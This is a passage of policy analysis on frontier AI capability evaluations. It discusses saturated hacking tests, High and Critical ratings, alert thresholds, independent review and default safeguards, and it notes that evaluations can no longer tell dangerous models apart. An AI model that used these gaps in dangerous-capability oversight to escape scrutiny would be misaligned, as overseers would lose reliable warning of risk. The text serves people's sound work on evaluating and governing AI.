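Precaution is the safer response to a saturated test when a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. But a rating can't distinguish between models if it applies to all of them, and OpenAI treated all its GPT-5.6 models as High in hacking. The Critical rating still separates Astra from the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical. If cheaper models also reach that level, the ratings will no longer show which models are more dangerous.

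Lower warning thresholds could give developers more time. According to gentic.news, the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities biases developers towards deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and intermediate thresholds would encourage caution. Google DeepMind already uses alert thresholds below its main ones. In 2025, it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for hacking but not the main one, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. However, an alert threshold helps only while the tests are hard enough. If it uses the same tests as the main threshold, models will pass it sooner, and after that it can no longer distinguish between them.

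Experts can distinguish between models that all get top scores, but outsiders have to trust the experts and the company that chose them. An independent reviewer with access can add more precise information. METR calculated a figure of 1.97, while the public report gave only an upper limit of 2.

A developer can apply basic safeguards to every new model by default and ask experts only whether it needs more. If the experts underestimate a model, their mistake does less damage because the basic safeguards are already in place. This approach works fairly well for biological weapons, where the main safeguards control what users can get from a model.

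It works less well for automated research, because much of the danger comes from the developer's own use of its models. The most direct precaution is to slow the research down, which burdens a developer far more than blocking some biology questions. Eadicicco reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay to announce the company's November pause on general releases. That precaution was also burdensome, but it limits what the public can use and does not by itself prevent the company from using stronger models to speed up its own research.
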